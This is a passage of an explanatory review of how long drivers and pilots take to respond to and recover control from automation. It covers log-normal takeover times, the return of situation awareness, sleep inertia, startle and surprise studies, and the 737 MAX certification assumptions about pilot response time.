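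One or more manufacturers with short average times probably supplied most of the cases. The four manufacturers' averages range from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, so the overall average would be at least about 1.40 seconds if each manufacturer counted equally. It is 1.14 seconds, so it must give more weight to manufacturers with more cases, and the slowest manufacturer can have supplied at most about one case in seven.

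These figures are good evidence that an alert, trained person who expects the automation to fail can respond in about a second, but they are almost no evidence of how quickly a commuter who has been watching a film would respond. Setting a Level 3 car's warning time from them would assume that its owner behaves like a paid test driver, even though the car's main attraction is that the owner doesn't have to.

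### Why averages mislead

Even an average from the right kind of driver can mislead, because takeover times have a long right tail. Few people can respond much faster than the typical driver, but a person can easily take two or three times as long. Liang and colleagues report this pattern throughout the literature. The slow responses pull the mean above the median. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 12% higher than the median in the 14 studies that reported both.

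A log-normal distribution describes this shape reasonably well. It means that the logarithms of the times follow the familiar bell curve, while the times themselves bunch up on the left and trail off to the right. Suppose that takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5. The logarithms then have a variance of

σ² = ln(1 + (1.5/3)²) = 0.223,

so σ is 0.472, and a mean of

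μ = ln 3 − σ²/2 = 0.987.

The median is e^μ, or 2.7 seconds, so the mean is 12% above the median, as in the real studies. Any other percentile is e^(μ + zσ), where z is that percentile's value on the standard bell curve (1.645 for the 95th). The table compares these percentiles with those of an ordinary bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation.

| Share of drivers who have responded | Log-normal | Ordinary bell curve |
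|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 s | 3.0 s |
| 95% | 5.8 s | 5.5 s |
| 99% | 8.1 s | 6.5 s |
| 99.9% | 11.6 s | 7.6 s |

The log-normal curve and the bell curve barely differ for most drivers, so they would be hard to tell apart in a small experiment, but they differ a great deal for the slowest drivers. With a time budget of 7 seconds, which many studies use, about 2.1% of drivers would not yet have touched the controls when time ran out under the log-normal curve, compared with 0.4% under the bell curve. For a fleet making 100,000 takeover requests a day, that would be roughly 2,100 late responses instead of 400.

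Anything that slows the average driver is likely to slow the slowest drivers by more. In Zhang and colleagues' data, groups with longer average takeover times also tended to have a wider spread of times (a correlation of 0.82). If holding a phone lengthened every takeover in the example by 26%, the mean would rise by 0.8 seconds, to 3.8, and the 99th percentile by 2 seconds, to about 10.

Some drivers respond even more slowly than a log-normal curve predicts. In Eriksson's simulator drives without the magazine, the middle half of the times spanned only 1.6 seconds, but the slowest was more than five times the median, which would be practically impossible under a log-normal curve fitted to the middle of the data. That driver was under no pressure, but a driver in an emergency might be asleep, and no smooth curve fitted to awake drivers' times will predict how long a sleeping driver takes.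 For this reason, Zhang and colleagues caution against using their averages to decide how much warning is safe.

In some studies, the average takeover time also excludes the slowest drivers. A driver whose simulated car hits an obstacle before they respond has no takeover time to record, so the average makes the group look faster than it was.

### What the experiments leave out

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. People in a simulator know that a crash cannot hurt them, so they may react more slowly than they would on the road. Zhang and colleagues think that simulators are more reliable for showing which conditions slow people down than for giving exact times. That seems right, so we can be more confident that using a handheld phone delays drivers than that their average time is 2.72 seconds.

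Other features of the experiments probably make people faster. Martens and Zhang (2020) note in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that participants know they are in an experiment. They have usually practised taking over, and they can guess that something will happen before the session ends. Favaro and colleagues told their participants that the automation might or might not hand back control, which is more warning than a car owner normally gets.

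Repetition has a similar effect. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, so many of the averages include second or later takeovers. Since drivers were about a second faster the second time, an average over several attempts will underestimate how long someone takes on their first takeover. Eriksson's participants took control about twelve times per drive, whereas a car owner might go for weeks without a request to take over.

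Researchers have also tested few truck drivers, and many papers did not report how drowsy the participants were or how long the car had been driving itself. Zhang and colleagues had to leave both factors out of their analysis, although they expected them to matter. The data therefore include almost no drivers who had sat through hours of uneventful automation and had never heard the alarm before, the group for whom a takeover time would be most useful.

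## How long understanding and steady control take to return

Drivers first steer or brake an average of 2.72 seconds after a takeover request, often before they know what is around them and well before they can hold the car steady. Fewer experiments have measured how long awareness and steady control take to return, and researchers agree less on how to measure them than on how to measure the first input. Some studies show people traffic and test what they remember, some track drivers' eyes, and some measure how long the steering takes to settle. Their results range from about 3 to 40 seconds, partly because they start timing at different moments.

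### Building a picture of the traffic

*How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) measured how quickly people take in a traffic scene when they don't have to drive. The study showed 34 people animated clips lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds, seen from the driver's seat of a car in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway. Four or six other cars were visible ahead or in the mirrors. After each clip, participants recreated its final moment by placing cars on a view from above and marking each one as slower than, faster than or as fast as their own. Half of the people saw a longer version of each clip and half saw a shorter version with the same ending, so an easier scene could not explain a better score.

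People learned some facts much sooner than others. They stopped getting better at placing cars in the correct lane after 3 seconds, at judging the number of cars after about 7, and at judging distances after about 12. Their errors in judging relative speed were still falling at 20 seconds, the length of the longest clip. Lu and colleagues explain that people have to find a car before they can watch how it moves. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation, because people at first looked about equally at the road and the mirrors, then looked at the mirrors less often.

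The result for speed probably exaggerates how long a driver needs to notice danger. The other cars' speeds differed from the driver's own by at most 9 km/h, so their distance from the driver changed by no more than 2.5 metres each second. The difference in speed is much easier to see when a driver approaches a stationary car at 100 km/h. But small differences matter when a driver has to judge whether a gap in the next lane will still be there in ten seconds.

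The times may be too short for most other purposes. The participants were young people at an engineering university, they knew what they would be tested on, and nobody had been reading or dozing beforehand. The other cars never braked or changed lanes. But real drivers don't need a complete map, because they can often ignore the cars behind them.

People were also poor judges of how much they had taken in. Those who found the task hard or felt they had too little time did not do clearly worse than the others. Having a car ask its driver "Are you ready?" would therefore be a poor way to find out.

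### A curve for counting cars

Lu, Happee and de Winter (2017), in *Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving*, fitted a curve to one of these results, the error in the number of cars. They divided each person's miscount by the true number of cars and averaged over all the clips of the same length. The fitted curve is

error(t) = 0.1801·e^(−0.5103t) + 0.0527,

where t is the number of seconds spent watching. After 1 second, e^(−0.5103) is 0.60, so the error is 0.108 + 0.053, or about 0.16. That is roughly one car in six. After 7 seconds the exponential has shrunk to 0.028, and the error is 0.005 + 0.053, or about 0.06.

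The constant, 0.0527, is the error that remains however long people watch. The rest of the error halves every 1.4 seconds (ln 2 divided by 0.5103), so most of the improvement comes in the first few seconds. The separate curves for the two traffic densities differ in ways the average does not show.

| Cars in the scene | Fitted error | Time for the removable part to halve | Error after 1 s | Error after 7 s |
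|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2611·e^(−0.8235t) + 0.0181 | 0.8 s | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.1475·e^(−0.3280t) + 0.0721 | 2.1 s | 0.18 | 0.09 |

With two more cars, people learned less than half as fast and ended up with four times the lasting error. The model behind the curves predicts both effects. It gives awareness t seconds after the alert as

S(t) = A·r·(1 − e^(−B·r·t)),

where A and B are constants and r is the greatest visual effort a driver can make divided by the effort the scene requires. If a busier scene halves r, awareness rises half as fast and towards a ceiling half as high.

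The curve describes only counting, and a driver who correctly counts six cars may still misplace two of them and not know which car is braking. It also starts when the person is already looking at the scene, so it leaves out the seconds spent noticing an alarm and putting down a phone. Six clip lengths are too few to show that the curve is exponential, and Lu and colleagues leave open whether another shape would fit better.

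The model's main simplification is to assume that the scene demands the same effort throughout. A car at 100 km/h travels almost 200 metres in 7 seconds. If another car changes lanes during that time, part of what the driver has just learned is out of date.

### Seeing what might go wrong

Drivers also have to anticipate dangers that are not yet visible, which researchers call latent hazards. For example, a van parked beside a pedestrian crossing may hide someone about to step out. An experienced driver glances at the edge of the van before anyone appears, and an eye tracker can record that glance.

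Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, used such glances to find out how much warning drivers need. In their simulator, some people drove by hand throughout. Others spent more than a minute on a task inside the car and were told not to look at the road, then had to take over 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard. Those who drove throughout detected nearly 40% more hazards than those who had 4 seconds. Drivers taking over needed at least 8 seconds to do as well as those who drove throughout.

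The 8-second figure is more useful than most because it comes from a comparison with people who drove by hand throughout, and they miss hazards too. But the researchers tested only four warning times, so the real threshold could be anywhere between 6 and 8 seconds, and it would probably differ on another road.

Vlakveld and colleagues also found that a little more time helped. Their drivers played a game on a tablet during a simulated trip of about 45 minutes and had to take over near eight latent hazards. On average, they looked at 29% of the hazards with 4 seconds of warning and 47% with 6 seconds, a typical warning time in simulator studies. Nobody drove by hand throughout, so we can't tell how many of the misses were due to automation.

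Another test is how soon drivers check their mirrors and speedometer. Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues (2018) state their conclusion in their title, *Transitioning to manual driving requires additional time after automation deactivation*. They worked with the German insurance industry's accident researchers, UDV, whose summary, *Takeover times in highly automated driving (level3)*, describes a simulator study of 60 drivers aged 20 to 76. The German research report, *Übergabe von hochautomatisiertem Fahren zu manueller Steuerung*, found that distracted drivers needed 12 to 15 seconds to look at the side mirror and the speedometer, up to 5 seconds longer than people driving by hand in the same situation.

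A late glance at the speedometer is not dangerous in itself. The report found that collisions and critical situations were about as common after manual driving as after automated driving. The delay matters most if the driver has to change lanes before looking in the mirror.

Some researchers recommend much longer warnings. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment by Tan and Zhang in which drivers' situation awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds of warning. This could be consistent with the 8 seconds that Samuel and colleagues found, since drivers may be able to spot one hazard long before they know everything useful about the road.

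### Deciding before the picture is complete

Drivers start steering while they are still working out what is happening. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, recorded the eye movements and arm muscle activity of 15 drivers steering around an obstacle in a simulator. They assumed that drivers had understood the scene when they stopped scanning the mirrors and fixed their gaze on the road ahead. They timed decisions from the first steering movement until drivers were looking a steady distance ahead. They considered control recovered when the balance between opposing arm muscles stopped fluctuating by more than 10%.

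By these measures, understanding took up the first 6 seconds after the takeover request, decisions ran from about 2.5 to 15 seconds, and control recovered between about 2.5 and 11 seconds, so all three overlapped. Every driver in the published examples began to steer before finishing the scan of the road, novices by 2.5 to 3.5 seconds and skilled drivers by 1 to 1.5 seconds. Skilled drivers regained steady muscle control after 5.8 to 7.2 seconds, compared with 9.3 to 10.8 seconds for novices.

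When the researchers cut the warning time, drivers finished scanning sooner, but the researchers think they may have understood less. Poorer understanding could also explain why most of the drivers who crashed in Zeeb and colleagues' study hit traffic in the neighbouring lane.

These times are somewhat uncertain. With only 15 people in three skill groups, one unusual driver could shift a group's range. A steady gaze is also weak evidence of understanding, because drivers look ahead to steer even when they do not yet understand the situation.

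### From taking control to driving steadily

The longest of the commonly cited times comes from *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), which studied 37 experienced drivers in a University of Leeds simulator, on a motorway at about 70 mph. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off whenever the driver looked away from the road for 10 seconds or more. Each time, the driver drove manually for a minute before the automation came back on. The researchers measured how far the car wandered in its lane and how many small steering corrections the driver made, in blocks of 5 seconds.

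For the first 10 seconds, both measures were low because the drivers had hardly begun to steer, not because they were in especially good control. The wandering and the corrections rose sharply between 10 and 15 seconds, then gradually levelled off. Lane position became stable 35 to 40 seconds after the automation had switched off.

The highlights of the same paper also mention about 15 seconds. This refers to the delay before drivers properly resumed control, which Merat and colleagues put at 10 to 15 seconds, while the longer time is how long it took for their control to become stable. Both are measured from when the automation switches off. If stabilisation time is instead measured from the driver's first deliberate input, as defined earlier, it was closer to 20 to 30 seconds in this experiment.

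Drivers did better when they could predict the switch. After the six-minute intervals, they looked at the road more consistently and made more steering corrections, which the researchers interpreted as more deliberate control. When the automation switched off because they were looking away, their gaze stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds. This is a problem for any system that tries to keep drivers attentive by handing back control when they stop paying attention.

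*Post-Takeover Proficiency* reports much shorter times. It analysed 704 takeovers by 58 drivers on simulated city streets. The drivers played a puzzle game on a phone while the car drove itself, and usually had 5 seconds of warning before taking over. Steering settled about 8 seconds after takeover, and speed settled after 8 to 10 seconds. Drivers' heart rates took more than 10 seconds to settle, and their skin conductance, a sign of arousal, had not settled when the measurements ended.

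Part of the gap between 8 and 40 seconds comes from the different starting points. The roads also differed, and a small steering error moves a car further sideways in a second at motorway speed than at city speed. How the researchers defined "settled" probably matters too. In the city study, a measure had settled once it no longer differed significantly from any later period, and the last period began only 12 seconds after the takeover, so a slow improvement over the following half-minute would have gone unnoticed.

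Neither study compared people's driving after it had settled with their own ordinary driving. Drivers may have levelled off at a worse standard than usual, or kept improving too slowly to detect. *Post-Takeover Proficiency* cites another team's experiment in which, for over five minutes after taking over, about a quarter of drivers spent more than 10 seconds of every minute outside their lane.

Drivers' own reports give times between those of the two studies. Kim and colleagues, whom the same paper cites, asked drivers to say "stable" when they felt fully in control. Drivers took an average of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds in the three experiments, and took longer when there was a crash ahead. People may need to drive steadily for a while before they are confident enough to say "stable".

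All of these times are longer than the 6 seconds of warning that simulator studies typically give. A driver may have to avoid the obstacle while still overcorrecting the steering. Drivers can also look calm while still under stress. *Post-Takeover Proficiency* suggests that they might cope worse if something else went wrong at that point, although it did not test this.

### Drivers woken from sleep

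People are slow and groggy for some time after waking, a state called sleep inertia. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, studied it in 24 people who had slept about four hours the night before. In three simulated drives, their seats reclined and they had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to nap. In a fourth, they stayed awake and listened to a podcast. An alarm then sounded, and they had 30 seconds to take over on a straight country road with no traffic, while the seat moved them upright.

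Drivers took 16.4 seconds on average to switch off the automation. This may understate how long a sleeping driver takes, because the average seems to include all 96 drives, and brain recordings showed that people were already awake at the alarm in 44 of them. But the generous time limit and the moving seat probably added a few seconds.

The brain recordings also showed how deeply people had been sleeping. People woken from all but the lightest sleep had stronger slow brain waves, which are typical of sleep, than people who had been awake, both during the takeover and for 30 seconds after it. Their hearts also beat about 9.5 beats per minute faster, so they were half asleep and under stress at the same time. Between 30 and 60 seconds after the takeover, neither difference was still statistically significant, but their average heart rate stayed higher for about four minutes.

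An earlier analysis of the same experiment found that people made more driving errors after deeper sleep, but their takeover times were not clearly longer than when people had been awake. Takeovers were clearly slower after light sleep, though there were only ten of these. A system that measured only how soon drivers pressed the button would therefore have missed the group that drove worst.

Tomzig and colleagues recommend either not waking drivers from deeper sleep to take over or giving them time to recover first. Aviation guidelines already advise pilots to wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. On an Air Canada flight in 2011, a first officer went back to work less than a minute after waking. The incident that followed injured seven passengers, and investigators identified sleep inertia as the main cause.

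### Does better awareness lead to a better takeover?

People who argue for longer warnings assume that drivers who know more about the traffic will take over better. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) tested this in *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making* by adding danger to the earlier clips. In some, a car ahead braked to a stop in the driver's lane. After each clip, 32 people had 5 seconds to choose between swerving left, swerving right, braking and doing nothing. They then rebuilt the scene as before.

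People who rebuilt the scene more accurately were not generally better at deciding what to do. Correct decisions had almost no correlation with errors in the number of cars (0.01) or in distance (−0.07). People who made fewer errors about speed tended to decide better (−0.43), though this correlation did not meet the study's strict standard for significance. If it holds up, knowledge of speed, which takes the longest to acquire, is also the most useful for making the decision.

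People sometimes made the right choice without being able to show why. When a car blocked the left lane and they correctly swerved right, they left that car out of their reconstruction 31% of the time. They may have forgotten the car by then, or used the information without storing it.

More time did not always help. In the dangerous clips, which lasted 3 to 9 seconds, people chose correctly about 75% to 80% of the time and did little better with the longer ones. Lu and colleagues think this is because the cars blocking an escape became apparent only near the end.

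In the one-second clips, the danger itself narrowed what people saw. Only 10% were looking at the rear-view mirror at the end of the dangerous clips, compared with 48% at the end of the harmless ones.

Even a driver who understands the situation may be too busy to respond well. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) compared situation awareness with spare capacity, which is a driver's ability to handle a task minus what the task demands. Two drivers may both know there is a van in the next lane, but the one who finds it easier to steer past the van has more spare capacity.

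In their simulator, 57 drivers each took over nine times, with 7 seconds each time to avoid a crash scene. The takeovers followed memory tasks of varying difficulty and happened in lighter or heavier traffic. The researchers analysed 466 of these takeovers. They trained a machine-learning model to predict how each takeover went, using driver characteristics such as age, experience and driving style. They then added measures of either awareness or spare capacity and checked how much the prediction error fell.

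| Outcome the model predicted | Fall in error after adding situation awareness | Fall in error after adding spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to look at the road | 9.7% | 1.2%* |
| Time to press the button for manual control | 9.2% | 2.8%* |
| Takeover time | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| Largest steering angle | 3.4%* | 10.0% |
| Hardest braking | 2.6%* | 13.1% |

\* Not statistically significant.

Awareness was most useful for predicting quick, almost reflexive responses. Spare capacity better predicted takeover time and how roughly people steered and braked. Once the model included spare capacity, adding awareness did not significantly improve these three predictions. Neither measure improved predictions of how close, in time, the car came to a collision.

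These results support the idea that knowing the situation is different from being able to handle it, but the experiment does not separate the two cleanly. Drivers rated both after each takeover, so someone who had just braked hard may have reported low capacity because of the braking. The awareness questionnaire also included a rating of spare attention, which seems close to spare capacity. The researchers counted some mirror glances as signs of awareness and time spent looking at the side mirrors as a sign of low capacity, but a driver checking for a gap could reasonably count as either.

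Still, both experiments suggest that a car can't predict whether a driver will take over well just from how much the driver knows about the traffic. A driver may understand the whole scene and still steer too hard, or remember little of it and choose the right maneuver.

The times below therefore can't simply be added together. Some of the stages overlap, and the clocks start at different points.

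| Stage | Measured time | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing which lanes other cars are in | About 3 s of watching | Memory test after video clips |
| Knowing how many cars there are and where | 7 to 12 s of watching | Memory test after video clips |
| Judging small differences in speed | 20 s of watching or more | Memory test after video clips |
| Spotting latent hazards as well as someone driving throughout | At least 8 s of warning | Eye tracking in a simulator |
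| Checking the side mirror and speedometer | 12 to 15 s | Simulator study of distracted drivers |
| Steady steering and speed in a city | 8 to 10 s after takeover | Simulator, with little measurement beyond 12 s |
| Steady lane position on a motorway | 35 to 40 s after the automation switches off | Simulator, measured for one minute |
| Feeling fully in control | 11.5 to 28.7 s on average | Drivers' own reports in three experiments |
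| Switching off the automation after a chance to sleep | 16.4 s on average | Simulator, apparently including drivers who were awake |
| Fading of sleep-like brain activity after deeper sleep | 30 to 60 s after takeover | Brain recordings in a simulator |

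## Startle and surprise in the first seconds

People in driving experiments usually know that they will eventually have to take over. When an alarm catches someone unprepared, two further reactions can interfere. Startle is the fast, involuntary bodily reaction to a sudden intense stimulus, such as a bang. Surprise is the mental reaction to an event that does not fit what the person expected. Pilots often use the two words interchangeably, but startle mostly wears off within a minute, while surprise can last until the person finds an explanation.

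### One without the other

Startle and surprise can occur separately. Lightning in a thunderstorm can startle a pilot who fully expects it, while a fuel gauge that sinks slowly for no obvious reason will surprise a pilot without startling them. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, note that automation surprises pilots quite often, usually without consequences.

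Pilots report surprise far more often than startle. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* cites an analysis of US incident reports from 1994 to 2013 that found 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle. Only 37% of the startle incidents involved an intense stimulus such as a loud noise. In the rest, some pilots may have been describing what researchers would call surprise.

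*Performance Recovery Following Startle* (Thackray, 1988) reviewed laboratory work on startle for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The reflex begins with a blink within a tenth of a second and runs down the body to the legs. It lasts about 0.3 seconds if mild and up to 1.5 seconds if intense. The heart speeds up and the palms sweat, much as they do after an injection of adrenaline, and people often feel something close to fear or anger. If they then decide the threat is real, the stress remains and may grow.

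Surprise interrupts what a person is doing and turns their attention to the unexpected event. Surprise has no fixed length. The crew at Cali, whose aircraft turned towards the wrong beacon, spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened.

### How long startle lasts

How long startle interferes depends on what the person has to do. Thackray's conclusions give three ranges.

| Task after the startle | How long startle interferes |
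|---|---|
| A simple response, such as pressing a button | People generally respond within 1 to 3 s |
| Continuous control, such as steering | Worst in the first 1 to 3 s, with a smaller effect for up to 10 s |
| Thinking, such as mental arithmetic | 17 to 60 s |

The first range comes partly from an experiment in which people had to press a button when they heard a pistol shot. They took about 0.95 seconds on average, but times ranged from 0.13 to 3.26 seconds. The slowest people also had the largest rises in heart rate and blood pressure. One of them said, "It took me a moment to realize what I had to do."

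Thackray ran a similar test with a very loud burst of noise. People took 0.89 seconds to respond to the first burst but only 0.42 seconds to respond to a second, which came after 50 quiet sounds. They averaged 0.37 seconds for the quiet sounds, so most of the extra delay had gone once they had heard the loud noise and practised the response.

Thackray and Mark Touchstone had people do a tracking task, in which they constantly corrected an error with a control, and interrupted them with a burst of noise. Their tracking was worst in the first 5 seconds and still measurably worse than usual after 10, long after the startle reflex had ended. The most affected third almost doubled their errors, while the least affected third hardly changed. People who were less skilled at the task beforehand tended to be affected more. Two other studies found that the effect lasted only 2 or 3 seconds, perhaps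 because their tasks were easier.

*Rate of Initial Recovery and Subsequent Radar Monitoring Performance* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1983) reports the experiment most like a takeover. People watched a simulated air traffic radar for an hour. The radar then failed, with either a loud or a quiet burst of noise, and they had to turn in their chairs and start a different task. Both groups took about 2.9 seconds on average to make their first response. Times varied more in the loud-noise group, because some people looked dazed while others began almost at once. That group also made more errors during the first minute.

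The people in these experiments were not in danger, so a real emergency may affect people for longer. *Startle Effect* (Jackman, 2012) describes an Airbus A340 flight from Caracas to Paris on which a gust set off the overspeed warning. The pilot who was not flying switched off the autopilot and held a nose-up input for six seconds that he later did not remember making. French investigators attributed his response and the first inputs of the Air France 447 crew to startle. Six seconds is at least four times as long as the startle reflex, so "startle" in accident reports seems to include the fright and confusion that follow the reflex.

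### Replacing the old explanation

An unexpected signal does not by itself slow people down much. Thackray describes an experiment in which secretaries had to press a button near their typewriters whenever a buzzer sounded, which happened once or twice a week for months. In the first month they took about 0.8 seconds to respond, a third longer than when they were ready for it. But they always knew what the buzzer meant, and surprise delays people more when they first have to work out what is going on.

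Landman and colleagues published a model of this process in 2017. Its central idea is the frame, a mental explanation of the situation that guides what a person expects, looks at and does. Suppose an automated car brakes hard on an empty motorway. In the model, the driver's response has five steps.

1. Before the event, the driver perceives things, judges what they mean, acts on them and perceives the result. The driver's frame, that the automation is working and the road is clear, guides this loop.
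2. The car brakes. The driver instantly judges this to be a threat, which causes startle and raises stress.
3. The driver looks up and sees nothing ahead, which does not fit the frame. If the mismatch is large enough, the driver is surprised. People can miss a smaller one because they expect everything to be normal.
4. The driver deliberately looks for an explanation. Perhaps there is something on the road after all, and the frame can stay. Perhaps it only needs another detail, such as a new speed limit. Or perhaps a sensor is faulty and the driver has to replace the frame, which Landman and colleagues call reframing. People tend to avoid this because it takes the most effort.
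5. The new frame makes the right action obvious, such as overriding the brakes. A driver who does not find one reacts to one thing after another without a plan.

Stress interferes most with the fourth step. It draws attention to whatever seems threatening, takes up working memory and makes it harder to see how pieces of information fit together. People under stress also prefer simple, familiar solutions. *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise* describes how their attention narrows to confirming the wrong frame when they should be looking for more information. Surprise can add to the stress, because it is frightening to realise in an emergency that you do not understand what is happening.

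The model combines several older theories and does not say how long each step takes. Like situation awareness, it becomes circular if the only evidence for a wrong frame is the pilot's mistake. But it does make a testable prediction. People who know what is coming can change their frame in advance, so they should respond faster and better to the same event than people who don't.

### Pilots in an unexpected stall

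Two earlier experiments had suggested this. According to Landman and colleagues, surprised pilots in both had substantial difficulty applying procedures they had learned, and those in the first also took longer to respond. In that experiment, reported in 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams gave airline pilots emergencies they knew from training but presented some of them in unfamiliar ways. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) links the study to recent fatal crashes in which pilots had not applied skills they had learned. In the second experiment, in 2014, Schroeder and colleagues tested pilots with surprise stalls.

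Neither study isolated the effect of surprise. Schroeder and colleagues had no comparison in which pilots expected the stall, so their pilots might have done just as badly if they had known it was coming. Casner and colleagues did not report checking whether their pilots were surprised.

Landman and colleagues designed an experiment to fill both gaps. Twenty airline pilots, with about 7,000 flight hours on average, first had a briefing on how to recover from a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. They then practised recovering from eight unusual situations in a moving simulator, four of them stalls. Finally, each pilot went through the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without, and half had the warned stall first.

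The researchers told the pilots that the warned stall would happen when they passed a landmark. Before the surprise stall, they told the pilots they had moved on to a different experiment, about illusions of movement. Just as the stall began, the researchers asked the pilots to rate how sick they felt on a scale next to the throttle, to make them look away from the instruments. A sudden tailwind then cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

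| Measure | Warned | Surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to the first control input | 2.02 s | 4.12 s |
| Average time from that input until the descent stopped | 22.8 s | 21.9 s* |
| Pilots who switched off the automatic throttle early enough | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pilots who began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pilots who pushed down long and hard enough, without pulling up too soon | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
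| Pilots who used the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average loss of altitude | 1,508 ft | 1,693 ft |

\* The difference is not statistically significant.

Surprise doubled the time to the first input, but some of that delay must come from the sickness scale, since the pilots were looking at it when the stall began. The errors are harder to explain by the scale. The pilots had practised the procedure earlier in the session, and its most important part is pushing the nose down. But when surprised, most of them either did not begin with that or made strong sideways control inputs at the same time. Fourteen of the 20 pilots followed fewer parts of the procedure when surprised, and none followed more.

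Still, every pilot recovered without a dramatic loss of altitude. Many did not follow the procedure even when they knew the stall was coming, so their practice had not made them fully proficient. Landman and colleagues accept that pilots with more training might have been less affected by the surprise.

The experiment does not fully separate surprise from startle. On a scale from 0 to 10, the pilots' average rating for surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4, and their average rating for startle rose from 1.2 to 4.3. Their anxiety ratings did not differ significantly between the two stalls, and their heart rates rose by about 14 beats per minute in both. This suggests that the pilots made more mistakes mainly because they were mentally unprepared, not because they were more afraid.

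A recent experiment at Delft suggests the opposite. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, had 26 professional pilots fly eight short scenarios in a simulated light aircraft. The scenarios included a lightning strike, a blank flight display, an engine failure and cargo that broke loose. The pilots heard a number every 2.5 seconds and clicked a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. After each flight, they rated their startle and surprise from 1 to 5.

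Answers were 0.049 seconds slower for each extra point of startle. Surprise had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for startle, the scenario and differences between pilots. Going from the lowest startle rating to the highest would add only about 0.2 seconds. This is less than the effect of the engine failure itself, which added 0.26 seconds compared with a normal take-off, apart from any startle or surprise.

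The two experiments do not necessarily conflict. Sorting odd numbers from even ones measures how much attention a pilot has to spare, not whether the pilot understands what is wrong with the aircraft. A surprised pilot could sort every number on time and still follow the wrong procedure. Chen and colleagues also suggest that their surprising events may have been too easy to explain.

### The 737 MAX and the four-second response

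Aircraft manufacturers have to assume how fast pilots will respond to a fault, because response time helps determine how dangerous the fault is. Boeing's assumptions for the 737 MAX were badly wrong. The aircraft's new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), lowered the nose when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. It moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS worked only while the pilots were flying by hand, so if it malfunctioned, they had to recognise and stop an automatic action while flying the aircraft themselves.

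Boeing determined that pilots could react to a malfunction of MCAS in 4 seconds or less, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. This helped to classify the fault as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Early in the programme, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

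In Landman and colleagues' experiment, surprised pilots took 4.12 seconds on average to make a first input, even though they had practised stalls that day. The two emergencies are too different to compare directly, but 4 seconds left little margin for a slow or confused crew.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how Boeing tested its assumptions. Boeing expected pilots to recognise the stabiliser's movement easily, counter it at once with the normal controls and, if it continued, follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. But it did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this movement, so it left out the other alarms such a sensor would set off.

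On the real flights, those alarms came before MCAS activated. When Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta in October 2018, the captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall, and his airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. Once the crew had retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for 10 seconds. The crew corrected it with the trim switches, and five seconds later MCAS started again. It paused for almost two minutes while the flaps were out, then activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few activations, and all 189 people on board died.

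A different crew had survived the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself and cut its electric power with two switches. The captain then turned the power back on, the problem returned, and he switched the power off again for the rest of the flight.

The second accident shows that knowing the procedure was not always enough. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had ordered a flight manual revision that described the problem and told crews to use the two switches. In March 2019, MCAS lowered the nose of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 for 9 seconds. The captain began a partial correction about 3 seconds after the movement stopped, or roughly 12 seconds after it began. The crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling back to stay level. Shortly before the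 crash, they seem to have turned the electric trim back on. MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

NTSB investigators concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alarms could affect pilots' responses. Landman and colleagues' model may explain why this matters. The crews could plausibly attribute the shaking column to a stall and the conflicting readings to faulty instruments, but neither explanation led to the right switches. Pilots in Boeing's simulator test had only a moving stabiliser to explain.

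The problem went beyond one manufacturer, because FAA guidance allowed such assumptions about pilots' responses. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alarm a fault could set off, and that the FAA develop methods for checking whether pilots respond as expected. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by an international panel, agreed that the guidance on how long pilots take to recognise and react to failures needed updating, and questioned whether certification takes enough account of startle. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) also blamed "faulty assumptions about pilot response times", along with flawed design criteria and production pressures.

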